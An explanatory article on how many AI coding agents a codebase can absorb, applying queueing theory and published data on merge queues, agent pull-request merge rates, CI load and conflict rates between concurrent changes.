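# How many coding agents one codebase can absorb: the evidence from large-scale continuous integration

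## How a change reaches the main branch, and how to reckon capacity

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores every file and the history of its edits. The main branch is the shared version of the code that everyone builds on and releases from. Some large companies, including Google and Uber, keep the code of many projects in a single repository, called a monorepo, and merge thousands of edits a day into its main branch. They rely on continuous integration (CI), in which developers merge often and machines automatically build and test the merged code.

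AI coding agents now produce many of these edits. A coding agent is a program, driven by a language model, that takes a task, edits the code, runs tests and submits the result. A company can run an agent fleet, meaning many agents at once, on one codebase. Starting another agent takes minutes, but its edits are of no use until they have been reviewed, tested and merged, and each of those steps can handle only a limited number of edits an hour. The question is how many agents a codebase can absorb before adding another only makes the queues longer.

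### The route of one change

A change is a set of edits that an author submits for merging as one unit. GitHub calls it a pull request, Uber and Meta call it a diff, and Google calls it a changelist. *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, by Uber engineers Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019), defines a change as the edits plus the build steps that must succeed before the edits can merge.

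A change starts in a private copy of the code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a session can run in its own "worktree", a separate directory with its own files and branch, so that agents don't edit each other's files. By default the copy starts from the main branch, but Claude Code fetches a new version of that branch only if nobody has done so in the past 24 hours, so the copy can start most of a day behind. The agent edits, builds and tests the code in its copy, and the tests cover only what that copy contains.

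The agent then submits the change for review, and a person or another program approves it or sends it back for amendment. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Google, submitting a change for review also starts automated tests, and more tests run after approval. Both sets of tests run before the change is merged.

By the time a reviewer approves the change, other changes have usually merged into the main branch. Many teams used to require every author to bring the change up to date and test it again before merging. According to GitHub's *Pull Request Merge Queue Limited Beta* (2021), those checks take 30 minutes or more on some projects, and everyone has to start over whenever somebody else's change merges in the meantime.

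A merge queue automates that chore. It tests each approved change in combination with those ahead of it and merges only the ones that pass. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* gives an example with two pull requests. The queue builds one temporary branch from the main branch plus the first request, and another from the main branch plus both. If both test runs pass, both requests merge. If the first request fails, the queue removes it, rebuilds the other temporary branch without it, and tests the second request again. A failure near the front of the queue therefore means retesting the changes behind it.

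Once merged, a change is part of the main branch. Engineers call a version of the code green if it builds and passes its required tests, and red if it does not. According to Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, a red main branch delays releases, and if a release goes wrong, engineers can return only to the last working version. Developers also run into failures they did not cause, or build on code that someone later removes.

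Running every test before every merge is too expensive for companies at Google's scale, so they run a second round of tests after the merge. When a change breaks a test at Google, the test takes one to two hours to start failing in this second round. Automatically undoing the change then takes from 30 minutes to several hours, and Kondareddy and colleagues put the total delay before the developer learns of the break at four hours or more in some cases. Release is the last step, and the release system uses the second-round results to determine which versions of the code are fit to ship.

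### Why two good changes can fail together

Merge queues exist because changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the standard example of two small edits, in a program with a function named `mult`. Suppose agent A renames the function to `multiply` and updates every call in its copy of the code. Agent B, whose copy still has `mult`, adds a new call to `mult` somewhere else. Both agents' tests pass. Git, the most widely used version-control system, combines edits by comparing lines of text. Because these edits are on different lines, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the merged program calls a function that no longer exists.

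In Aviator's *What's a bors, and Why (Don't) You Want It?*, a lead contributor to the merge bot bors-ng calls this the "classic example" of the problem. It often slips through because people review the two changes separately. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (Towqir, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which many failed builds after a merge came from this pattern, where one side changes or removes a definition while the other adds a new use of it.

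*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between changes. A textual conflict is one that Git detects, because both changes edit the same lines or one deletes a file that the other edits. A build conflict is one that Git doesn't detect but that stops the merged code from compiling. In a semantic conflict, the merged code compiles but behaves wrongly, because each change relied on something that the other altered. Only tests can catch a semantic conflict, and only if one of them exercises the affected behaviour.

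A queue operator cares mostly about whether changes fail in combination. Uber's engineers say a series of *n* changes has a real conflict when the first *n* − 1 together do not break the main branch, the *n*th alone does not break it, and all *n* together do. The text of the changes may or may not overlap. Uber had such a conflict before launching a new version of its rider app. Hundreds of changes that had each passed their tests individually merged within minutes, and together they made the app markedly slower. Engineers spent several hours searching the history for the few changes responsible, and new changes kept arriving until the company had to block the main branch.

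Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 GitHub repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as at least one other agent's pull request in the same repository. Pull requests that overlap in time don't necessarily conflict, but for most agent changes a test result from a private copy is provisional, and somebody has to test the changes together.

### An example repository

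The estimates that follow use one invented repository. Its numbers are round, and no company reported them.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents at work | 100 |
| Submissions per agent | one every two hours, around the clock |
| Submissions in total | 50 an hour, 1,200 a day |
| Length of one merge test run | 30 minutes |
| Changes with a real fault | 5%, or 60 a day |

A real fault here means an error in the change's own code that makes it fail its tests, whatever else is in the queue. The 50 submissions an hour include second attempts. Thirty minutes is a plausible middle value for a test run. GitHub gave that figure for some projects, and Uber's engineers used it in their own rough calculations.

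### The slowest stage sets the rate

A change passes through several stages on its way to the main branch. Each stage has a capacity, the number of changes it can handle in an hour when it is never idle, and the stage with the least capacity is the binding limit. If reviewers can handle 20 changes an hour and the merge queue can handle 60, at most 20 changes an hour reach the main branch. Doubling the speed of the merge queue would not raise that rate, and doubling the number of agents would only leave more changes waiting for review.

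Stages differ in how much of the traffic reaches them, which complicates the comparison slightly. If people review only one change in five, a review team that can read 10 changes an hour keeps up with 50 submissions an hour. The opposite happens at a stage that has to process some changes twice, for instance because a test failed at random and had to run again. Let *r* be the number of changes one agent submits per hour, *v* the average number of times a submitted change passes through a given stage, and μ that stage's capacity per hour. The most agents the stage can serve is then

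N = μ / (r × v).

In the example repository, *r* is 0.5, so a stage that handles every change exactly once can serve two agents for each change it can process per hour.

This formula gives an upper limit, but no one would want to operate at it. The reasons come from two results in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### Little's law

The more general result is Little's law, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

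L = λ × W.

In Little's law, L = λW, L is the average number of items in progress, λ (lambda) is the rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time an item spends in the system, including waiting. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) illustrates this with a semiconductor factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average. The average wafer therefore takes 45 days to get through, which can be calculated without tracking individual wafers.

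The law comes from calculating the same total in two ways. Adding up the number of changes in progress over every moment of a month gives a total in change-hours. Adding up the hours that each change spent in progress gives the same total, apart from changes that straddle the start or end of the month. Dividing the total by the hours in the month gives L, and dividing it by the number of changes gives W. The number of changes divided by the hours in the month is λ, so L = λW. The law holds for any number of servers, any order of service and any spread of processing times, as long as the system is in a steady state. Even if the system is never steady, as in a shop with busy and quiet hours, the law holds exactly over any period that begins and ends with the system empty.

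In the example repository, if a change takes six hours on average from submission to merging, 50 changes per hour × 6 hours = 300 changes are open at any time. If the average fell to one hour, 50 would be open. Faster merging shortens the wait and also gives changes fewer chances to conflict, since each open change can conflict with the others.

The law also applies when agents wait for one change to merge before they start the next. Suppose the example repository tested and merged changes one at a time. At 30 minutes a run, it would merge two an hour. The 100 agents are then the items in progress, always either writing or waiting, so 100 = 2 × (2 + waiting time in hours), and the waiting time is 48 hours. Each agent would work for two hours out of every 50. Four agents that never had to wait would get as much merged.

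If the agents start the next task without waiting, the queue grows instead. One day's 1,200 submissions need 600 hours, or 25 days, of testing. Uber's engineers did the same calculation for 1,000 changes a day and found that the last change would wait more than 20 days.

### Waiting near full use

Little's law links the number in progress to the waiting time, but gives neither of them on its own. For that one needs a model of the queue. The simplest has a single server that handles one change at a time, with changes arriving at random at an average rate λ and processing times that vary at random around an average of 1/μ. The share of time the server is busy is ρ = λ/μ. In the long run the chance of finding *n* changes at the stage is (1 − ρ) × ρⁿ, which makes the average number there ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing by λ, as Little's law allows, gives the average time a change spends at the stage, from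 arrival to completion:

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

The important quantity is the gap between capacity and demand. A hypothetical stage that takes one minute per change on average has a μ of 60 changes an hour. Suppose the fleet grows while each agent still produces one change every two hours, as in the example.

| Agents | Changes an hour | Share of capacity in use | Average changes at the stage | Average time at the stage |
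|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 50% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 96 | 48 | 80% | 4 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 50 | 83% | 5 | 6 minutes |
| 108 | 54 | 90% | 9 | 10 minutes |
| 114 | 57 | 95% | 19 | 20 minutes |
| 118 | 59 | 98% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 119 | 59.5 | 99% | 119 | 2 hours |
| 120 | 60 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

Going from 60 agents to 96 adds three minutes to each change's delay, while going from 118 to 119 adds an hour. Changes arrive in bursts, and a stage can only clear a burst with its spare capacity. At 98% use it has almost none, so the next burst arrives before the last one has cleared. Third Bit's *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) recommends never planning for more than 80–85% use where delay matters, which for this stage means 96 to 102 agents, not 120.

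Real stages fit the model only roughly. When test runs take nearly constant time, the wait in line is about half as long as in the model, though it still grows without limit as utilization approaches 100%. Launching agents in batches on the hour makes arrivals burstier than the model assumes. Many stages also have several servers, which lets them run somewhat closer to full before delays become serious. The 80% rule is a reasonable default for planning, but a team's measurements of its own queue are better.

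With the 80% allowance, the number of agents a stage can serve becomes

N = 0.8 × μ / (r × v).

If the example repository merges one change at a time, μ is two changes an hour and it can support three agents. To support all 100 of its agents, it would need a capacity of 62.5 changes an hour, about 31 times as much, with the test run still taking 30 minutes. Review and post-merge testing need the same calculation, each with its own μ and *v*. All of these calculations use the same *r*, so an error in *r* affects every result.

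## Measuring how many changes a fleet of agents submits

The number of changes one agent submits per hour, *r*, depends as much on how a team hands out work as on the agent. If the example repository's agents worked on fifteen-minute bug fixes rather than two-hour tasks, they would submit 400 changes an hour instead of 50. The two hours also include any time an agent spends waiting for its own tests, so speeding up those tests sends more changes to reviewers.

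The size of each change also affects *r*. If a team splits a two-hour task into four small changes, *r* is four times as high for the same code. Reviewers often prefer small changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) quotes a maintainer who wrote of one agent's pull request, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs", and reports that agents' unmerged pull requests tended to be somewhat larger than merged ones. But every change, however small, needs its own test run and its own place in the merge queue, so splitting work makes review easier and adds load on the machines.

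Retries are easy to count twice. New code that an agent submits after its tests fail counts toward *r*, while a rerun of the tests on unchanged code counts toward *v*, the number of passes per change. GitHub keeps a revised pull request under its original number, so counting only opened pull requests leaves out resubmissions.

### How many submitted changes merge

Ehsani and colleagues followed the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Xu and colleagues examined for overlap. About 71.5% were merged, but the rate varied widely between agents.

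| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |

Codex accounts for about two thirds of the total. Without it, the merge rate is 51%. I would not read the table as a ranking of quality, because developers gave the agents different tasks in different repositories. Developers who check the work before opening a pull request will also see a larger share of their pull requests merge than those who let the agent open them unchecked. The merge rate also varied by type of task, at 84% for documentation changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, so I would treat the percentages as a starting guess.

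Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests to learn why they failed, and 562 were still accessible. In 38% of the sample, no person had engaged with the pull request before it closed. Another 23% duplicated another pull request, 17% failed the project's builds or tests, and 4% added unwanted features. The researchers balanced the sample across the five agents, so Codex has less weight in these figures than in the full set.

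Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from the same collection. They read 326 that had closed without merging. Most often, tests had failed or another pull request had already fixed the problem. Duplicates were a common reason for not merging in both studies. They come from poor coordination, and a larger fleet will produce more of them unless something stops two agents from taking the same task.

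A change that never merges still uses capacity, because tests that run on submission have to handle all 50 changes an hour in the example repository. If 71.5% of those eventually merged, about 36 an hour would reach the main branch, and at 51% about 25 would. Tests after merging only have to handle the changes that merge, while the merge queue also has to handle approved changes that fail there. Assuming 50 an hour at every stage is the cautious choice.

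### Rates from individual teams

The most detailed account of a burst of agent changes comes from Effect, an open-source TypeScript library. In September 2026 Kit Langton, a developer at the company Anomaly, found a bug in the library and set agents running OpenAI's Astra model to look for others. *Astra vs. The Boys* (Arnaldi, 2026) reports that Langton opened 91 pull requests on 2 September, 84 on the 3rd and 31 on the 4th. The project's published total is 207, which includes one from August. The project merged 195 of these and closed the other 12 unmerged. The median time from opening to merging was 6 hours 48 minutes.

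Even on its busiest day, Effect received fewer than four pull requests an hour, averaged over 24 hours. By the second day, the pull requests had used up the project's quota of GitHub test machines and were arriving faster than the tests could run. The maintainers asked another company, Namespace, for help, and it donated faster machines within about 30 minutes. The example fleet would submit about 13 times as many changes as Effect received on its busiest day.

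The 94% merge rate is a poor measure of how good the changes were when submitted. One maintainer, Tim Smart, merged 193 of them and wrote, "I had to fix up every PR because the quality was average", though Smart thought the agents had found good bugs. Smart used a second group of agents to investigate and revise the pull requests, and sent their work back when it fell short. One fix, for line endings, came with 90 test cases, and Smart kept three. On the third day Smart asked Langton to stop, because the agents had moved on to obscure cases in internal tools.

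Arnaldi does not say how many agents Langton ran, so the episode gives a rate for the fleet but not for each agent. Company figures also lack a per-agent rate. The AAIF, an industry body linked to the Linux Foundation, cites figures from two companies in an article promoting its conference. A Place for Mom built a software platform with agents from the start and produced 3,478 pull requests across four repositories in ten months, of which it merged 2,822 (81%). That is about 11 submissions a day, or three a day per repository. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from people and agents together, or about 60 an hour around the clock. The example repository's 50 an hour is therefore close to the rate for all of Datadog. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, has reported doubling its merge rate, but that does not give an hourly figure.

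### GitHub's traffic

GitHub can see the growth across millions of repositories. In October 2025 it began a plan to raise its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time. In April GitHub (2026) attributed the change to agents, whose use had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. Activity on GitHub has since risen well past the April peaks.

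| Period | Merged pull requests a month | Commits a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43 million | about 1 billion in the whole year |
| Peak by April 2026 | 90 million | 1.4 billion |
| August 2026 | about 130 million | 2.9 billion |
| September 2026 | about four times the level a year earlier | 7.4 billion |

The 2025 figures come from heise online's *GitHub* (2025), and the August figures from GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives the latest totals, which Hüber's *GitHub* dates to September.

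The commit column is hard to trust as a single series. A commit is one saved set of edits, and a pull request can contain many. Tom's Hardware reports a sixfold rise in a year, which would put September 2025 at about 1.2 billion commits, more than GitHub's 2025 report gave for that whole year. Hüber reports a fivefold rise, which implies an even higher count for September 2025. GitHub has probably counted different things at different times, which may also explain part of the jump from 2.9 billion to 7.4 billion.

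Commits also grew faster than merged pull requests, from about 16 per merged pull request in the April figures to about 22 in the August figures. Many commits never belong to a pull request, so neither ratio describes a typical change. Fleet rates quoted in commits, such as the peak of about 1,000 an hour that Cursor reported for its agents, are therefore hard to compare with a merge queue's capacity, which is measured in changes.

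EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. If the growth was steady, the number of agent-drafted pull requests doubled about every ten weeks, so a value of *r* × N measured in spring could be badly out of date by autumn.

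Every customer's pipeline depends on GitHub's own capacity. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) said it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. It still had several capacity failures in August. On 6 August, the service that runs customers' tests was so close to its limits that a routine software update, which briefly reduced capacity, led to an incident lasting almost 11 hours. After another failure on 26 August, GitHub (2026) wrote that shared infrastructure had "not kept up with our month-over-month actions growth". According to *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026), GitHub has since redesigned its storage so that thousands of agents can push code to one repository at once. The redesign does not increase a team's capacity to review or test that code.

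### What CircleCI's data can show

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies, so it can compare activity before and after merging. Its *2026 State of Software Delivery Report* covers more than 28 million workflows, or automated runs, from September 2025. It separates runs on the main branch from runs on feature branches, where developers work on changes before merging them.

| Group | Feature-branch runs, change in a year | Main-branch runs, change in a year |
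|---|---|---|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +85% | +26% |

CircleCI concludes that most teams now write code faster than they can integrate it. Its follow-up, the *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report*, found a similar pattern at the median in data from March 2026, with feature-branch runs up 7.7% and main-branch runs flat.

I think the direction is believable, but we can't conclude much more than that from the table. For the top 5%, CircleCI also reports a 97% rise in runs on all branches. A total can't grow faster than all of its parts, and 97% is higher than both 85% and 26%, so the three figures can't describe one fixed group of teams. CircleCI evidently ranks each kind of run separately, and it says in its follow-up that the percentile figures measure individual workflows.

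The number of pipeline runs also differs from the number of changes. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, points out that pipeline runs are neither deployments nor finished features, and argues that only main-branch throughput means much. But even main-branch runs can undercount changes. CircleCI would probably count a merge queue's temporary branches as feature branches, and if the queue merges several changes together, one main-branch run may cover them all. A team that adopted such a queue could therefore merge more changes while its main-branch runs stayed flat. CircleCI also has a commercial interest in its findings, because it sells tools for the bottleneck it describes.

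The follow-up also reports a median of 3.9 feature-branch runs per main-branch run, and 1.3 in the 20 organisations with the most main-branch activity. This ratio is a rough proxy for retries, but it also includes runs for changes that never merged. In those 20 organisations, contributors average 11.8 main-branch runs a day, which CircleCI describes as 12 successful updates. But code pushes trigger only 68% of these organisations' pipelines, and schedules and other automation start the rest. If the same share held on the main branch, pushes would account for about eight of the 11.8 runs. The rate is also per contributor, and one contributor may be running many agents.

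CircleCI's flat median is consistent with GitHub's fourfold growth. GitHub's totals include millions of new repositories and give the heaviest users the most weight, while a median describes the typical case. The same effect appears in CircleCI's own data, where total runs rose 59% on average but only 4% at the median. Neither company's data gives a value of *r* for a particular codebase.

### What to measure in one's own repository

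A few weeks of a team's own records will give a better estimate than any of these figures. Most of the data is already in the code host's history and the test system's logs.

| Measurement | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Hours in which agents are writing, testing or waiting, from session logs |
| Submissions per agent-hour (*r*) | New pull requests plus resubmissions with new code, split by type of task |
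| Busiest hour | The highest hourly count of submissions, alongside the average |
| Test runs per submission | All runs divided by submissions, with reruns of unchanged code listed separately |
| Share merged | Follow each change until it merges or closes, and record why it closed |
| Time open | The mean time from submission to merging or closing, because Little's law needs a mean |
| Size | Lines and files changed, for merged and unmerged changes |

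It helps to take these measurements at two fleet sizes, such as 10 agents and then 20. If the second ten agents add fewer merged changes than the first ten, the records should show whether duplicates, failed tests or waiting caused the difference. Multiplying the 10-agent rate by ten to estimate the output of 100 agents does not account for these added losses.

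## Estimating how often concurrent changes collide

Textual conflicts are quick to find because Git can merge two changes in memory and list the files it cannot combine. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, timed 5,940 such merges on local copies. The median merge took 0.02 seconds, and 95% took half a second or less. A team with 25 pending changes could therefore check all 300 pairs in a few minutes at most.

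Finding a real conflict requires testing each change alone and then both together. At 30 minutes a run, testing those 300 combinations would take 150 machine-hours. Each run must also use the same tests. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) first ran each agent's patch against only its own task's tests, but ran the merged patches against both tasks' tests. A patch that broke the other task's tests on its own therefore looked like a conflict. Once they ran every test in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to test files, nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared.

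### Uber's two curves

The best public data on real conflicts comes from Uber's Android and iOS repositories, where Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured them over nine months. They looked at changes that were pending at the same time and "potentially conflicting", which roughly means that the changes touched the same logical parts of the repository. The chance that the newest change had a real conflict with those ahead of it was 5% with two such changes pending and 40% with sixteen.

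A second curve, covering a year, shows how often changes of different ages broke the main branch. A change's age is how far behind the main branch it was when its author submitted it. Changes one to ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the branch. This counts every kind of breakage, so some were probably ordinary faults that earlier tests had missed. An agent that spends two hours on a task without updating its copy submits a change at least two hours old.

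### From one pair to many

Two points on a curve are not enough to plan with, but a simple model can fill in the rest. Let *p* be the chance that a new change conflicts with any one of the changes ahead of it. It avoids a conflict with that one change with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* changes in total and the pairs are independent, it avoids all *n* − 1 of the others with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance of at least one conflict is therefore

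P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Uber's figure for two changes gives *p* = 5%. For sixteen changes, the formula predicts 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, well above the 40% Uber observed.

The most likely reason is that some changes are much riskier than others. Suppose half of all changes never conflict with anything, and the other half conflict with each change ahead of them 10% of the time. The average for one pair is still 5%. With fifteen changes ahead, the risky half has a conflict 79% of the time, so the average across all changes is 40%. This mixture matches both of Uber's figures, but other mixtures would too. Uber's definition probably also lowers the figure for long series, because it leaves out any series whose earlier changes already fail together, and the remaining series should contain fewer risky changes.

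Fitting the formula to the 40% figure instead gives *p* = 1 − 0.6^(1/15), or about 3.3%. No single value of *p* fits both points, so it is safer to use the two values as a range.

| Changes pending in the same part of the code | Chance that the newest conflicts, *p* = 3.3% | Same, *p* = 5% | Observed at Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 14% | |
| 8 | 21% | 30% | |
| 16 | 40% | 54% | 40% |
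| 25 | 56% | 71% | |

The table gives the risk to one change. The number of conflicting pairs in the group grows faster, because *n* changes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. At *p* = 3.3%, sixteen changes contain about four conflicting pairs on average, and thirty-two contain about seventeen.

### How often agents' changes clash as text

Uber's data predates coding agents. Two 2026 studies measured how often agents' pull requests conflict, but both counted textual conflicts only.

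Xu and colleagues replayed merges between pull requests that had been open at the same time. Ten very active repositories account for 91% of all such pairs in their data, so they took only one pair from each repository. In 625 repositories, both pull requests came from the same agent product, such as Codex. In the other 122, they came from different products. Those 122 were all the repositories where pull requests from different products overlapped. For each of the 747 pairs, the researchers fetched both branches, found their latest common ancestor and had Git attempt the merge. They could not evaluate 31 pairs, mostly because someone had deleted a branch.

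Of the 601 pairs from the same agent, 119 (19.8%) conflicted, compared with 48 of the 115 pairs (41.7%) from different agents. Source code made up 84% of the conflicted files. In 58% of the reported conflicts, both sides had edited the same part of a file. In another 27%, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15%, both had created the same file with different contents.

Subramanian and colleagues no longer attribute the gap between 19.8% and 41.7% to mixing agents. Their follow-up compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. Same-agent pairs conflicted in 17 of them (28.3%) and mixed pairs in 26 (43.3%), a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.078). Repositories that attract several agent products seem to have more conflicts anyway.

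The follow-up also found that many conflicts arose because the two agents had started from different versions of the main branch. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests edited no file in common. One branch carried other people's newer edits, and these clashed with the other agent's work. The researchers could rebuild 48 of these 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. At most 119 of the 715 pairs in this analysis, or 17%, would therefore still conflict if both agents had started from the same version.

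*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measures how often an agent's pull request conflicts with its base branch. From 932,791 agent pull requests, the researchers kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without merging. They could simulate the merge in Git for 107,026 of these, and 29,609 (27.67%) had conflicts. For closed requests, they used the base branch as it stood at closing time.

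The conflict rate ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI Codex. It also rose with the size of the request, from 10% for changes of about two lines to nearly 30% for changes of about 25 lines. Beyond roughly 46 lines it levelled off at 32–33%, then fell slightly for the largest requests. Splitting work into smaller changes should therefore reduce textual conflicts, but only if the pieces are very small.

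The sample leaves out every merged pull request, because Git keeps no record of conflicts that someone resolved before merging. Conflicts are one reason pull requests fail to merge, so the 27.67% probably overstates the rate for agent changes as a whole.

These percentages and Uber's measure different things, so comparing them does not show that agents' changes collide several times as often as people's.

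| Source | What was combined | Which changes | What counted as a conflict | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | The newest change with the others pending | Changes to the same logical parts of two Uber repositories | Changes fail together though sound separately | 5% with two, 40% with sixteen |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests | One pair from each of 716 open-source repositories | Git cannot merge the text | 19.8% same agent, 41.7% different agents |
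| Ogenrwot and Businge | One pull request with its base branch | 107,026 agent pull requests that had not merged | Git cannot merge the text | 27.67% |

Uber counted only changes that touched related code, whereas Xu and colleagues paired any two requests that were open together. The agent studies, in turn, miss every conflict that merges cleanly and then fails its tests. Git detects a textual conflict before any tests run, and the author has to redo the merge, while a conflict that appears only in testing uses up a test run and may hold up the changes behind it.

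### Real conflicts between agents

Only Xia and colleagues have tried to measure real conflicts between agents' patches directly. They took pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a Python web framework, that edited at least one file in common. Agents redid both tasks from the same starting version without seeing each other's work. One of the 834 runs on 417 pairs produced a real conflict.

That is far below Uber's 5%, but the way the pairs were selected explains at least part of the gap. The researchers discarded pairs whose original patches had textual conflicts, about 36% of candidates in one batch. They also suspect that development and review had already made the original pull requests compatible, leaving few conflicts for the agents to run into.

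They then built tasks in which a collision was likely. A script changed the interface of a Django helper function while an agent, unaware of this, wrote code that called the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%), although the text merged without conflicts. When the researchers gave the agent a short message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. The message was complete and accurate, and agents working at the same time may not describe their changes to each other as well.

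A range from 0.1% to 97% is too wide to be much use for planning. Until someone publishes real-conflict rates from a working fleet of coding agents, Uber's 3.3–5% is the best starting guess for *p*.

The pair formula also leaves out collisions among three or more changes that are harmless two at a time. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds such relations into 581 new pull requests written for 18 real repositories, with a queue of 32 or 33 requests for each. Some requests conflict, some work only if others merge with them, and some duplicate each other or should never merge at all. The largest set that can safely merge has 22 to 27 requests, depending on the repository. The repositories' public tests don't detect 12% to 42% of the relations, depending on the queue.

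The researchers compared six language models with simple queues that try requests in order and keep whatever passes the public tests. The main score measures how well a system handles groups of related requests, and a system that merges nothing earns 19.0%. The best simple queue scored 53.1%. Three models beat it, led by Claude Opus 4.8 with 66.6%. But only 8 of 324 model runs merged a safe set of the largest possible size with no failed proposals, and 226 merged something unsafe. When the researchers told the models how the requests were related, scores rose to between 77.5% and 99.1%, so much of the difficulty seems to be spotting those relations.

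These scores come from models released in the first half of 2026, and stronger ones may do better. The mix of relations is also designed, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often they occur in practice. Still, passing the public tests was not enough to make a queue safe. All three simple queues got zero on a stricter score that gives no credit to a run with any unsafe merge.

### Finding independent areas

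In a large codebase, most changes are independent of each other. A fix to a payments service cannot break the tests of a photo editor if neither uses the other's code. A team can check this in the build graph without running any tests.

Build systems such as Bazel and Buck divide code into targets, each consisting of source files, a list of the other targets it needs, and build instructions. A change affects every target whose files it edits and every target that depends on one of those, directly or indirectly. If two changes affect no target in common, they can usually merge in either order or in parallel.

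Ananthanarayanan and colleagues detect affected targets by giving each one a hash, a short code computed from its source files and the hashes of everything it depends on. Editing a target's source files or anything it depends on therefore changes its hash. In their example, target Y depends on target X, and target Z starts out independent of both. Change 1 edits X. Change 2 edits Z and makes it depend on one of the other two.

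| Target | Hash on the main branch | With change 1 | With change 2 | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Change 1 affects X and Y, while change 2 affects only Z. The changes potentially conflict, though a simple comparison would call them independent because the two lists don't overlap. With both changes applied, Z has the hash 7, which it had under neither change alone, so it now contains code that nobody has tested.

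Checking directly whether two changes collide means constructing the build graph with each change alone and with both together. For *n* changes, that comes to roughly *n*² graphs, and one graph can take several minutes in a large repository. Over five months, only 7.9% of changes to Uber's iOS repository altered the graph's structure. When neither change in a pair does so, comparing their lists of affected targets is enough. If changes pair up at random, about 85% of pairs need only this comparison.

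For each remaining pair, Uber merges the main branch's graph with the two graphs produced by applying each change separately. It marks the targets that each change affects and passes the marks on to the targets that depend on them. In the example, the mark from change 1 spreads from X and Y to Z, which change 2 has already marked. If any target ends up with both marks, the changes may conflict. This method needs only about one graph per change.

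How much a team gains from merging changes in parallel depends on the structure of its dependency graph. Uber's iOS repository had a deep graph with only a handful of targets at the outermost level, so many changes conflicted and few could merge in parallel. A large change that affects many targets can also conflict with nearly every change that follows it, according to *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper also notes that the merge queues of GitHub and GitLab did not use dependency graphs to detect conflicts, so one failure could force unrelated changes to restart their tests.

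The graph can both overpredict collisions and miss them. Most changes that share a target work together, as Uber's 5% figure shows. A change to one service can also break another that it communicates with over a network, though the graph may not link them.

Teams without a build graph can compare lists of edited files, but this is a much weaker signal. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.38% of 577,045 overlapping pairs of agent pull requests shared a file, and a third of the pairs that did shared only files such as configuration and documentation. A rule based on file lists would also have missed 47.3% of the conflicts in their replay, because those conflicts involved no shared file.

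File overlap can still give developers a useful early warning. *ConE* (2021) describes a Microsoft tool that flags pull requests with overlapping edits, especially to files that people rarely edit at the same time. The tool assessed 26,000 pull requests in 234 repositories and made 775 recommendations, of which developers rated 554 useful.

Some files are edited so often that otherwise separate changes overlap in them. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, Memon, Gao and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 changes that Google's developers and tools made in February and March 2016. Breakages were less common in files with two recent authors than in files with one, but significantly more common with three or more. The researchers guess that two authors catch each other's mistakes and that communication breaks down in larger groups. Of the files edited 42 times, 77% appeared in a change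 that switched some test between passing and failing, compared with a very small share of the files edited once.

These are correlations, and the files that many people edit may simply be the hardest to get right. Still, agents that can't see each other's work are like a large group of authors who don't talk to each other, so a team would do well to split up its most edited files before adding agents.

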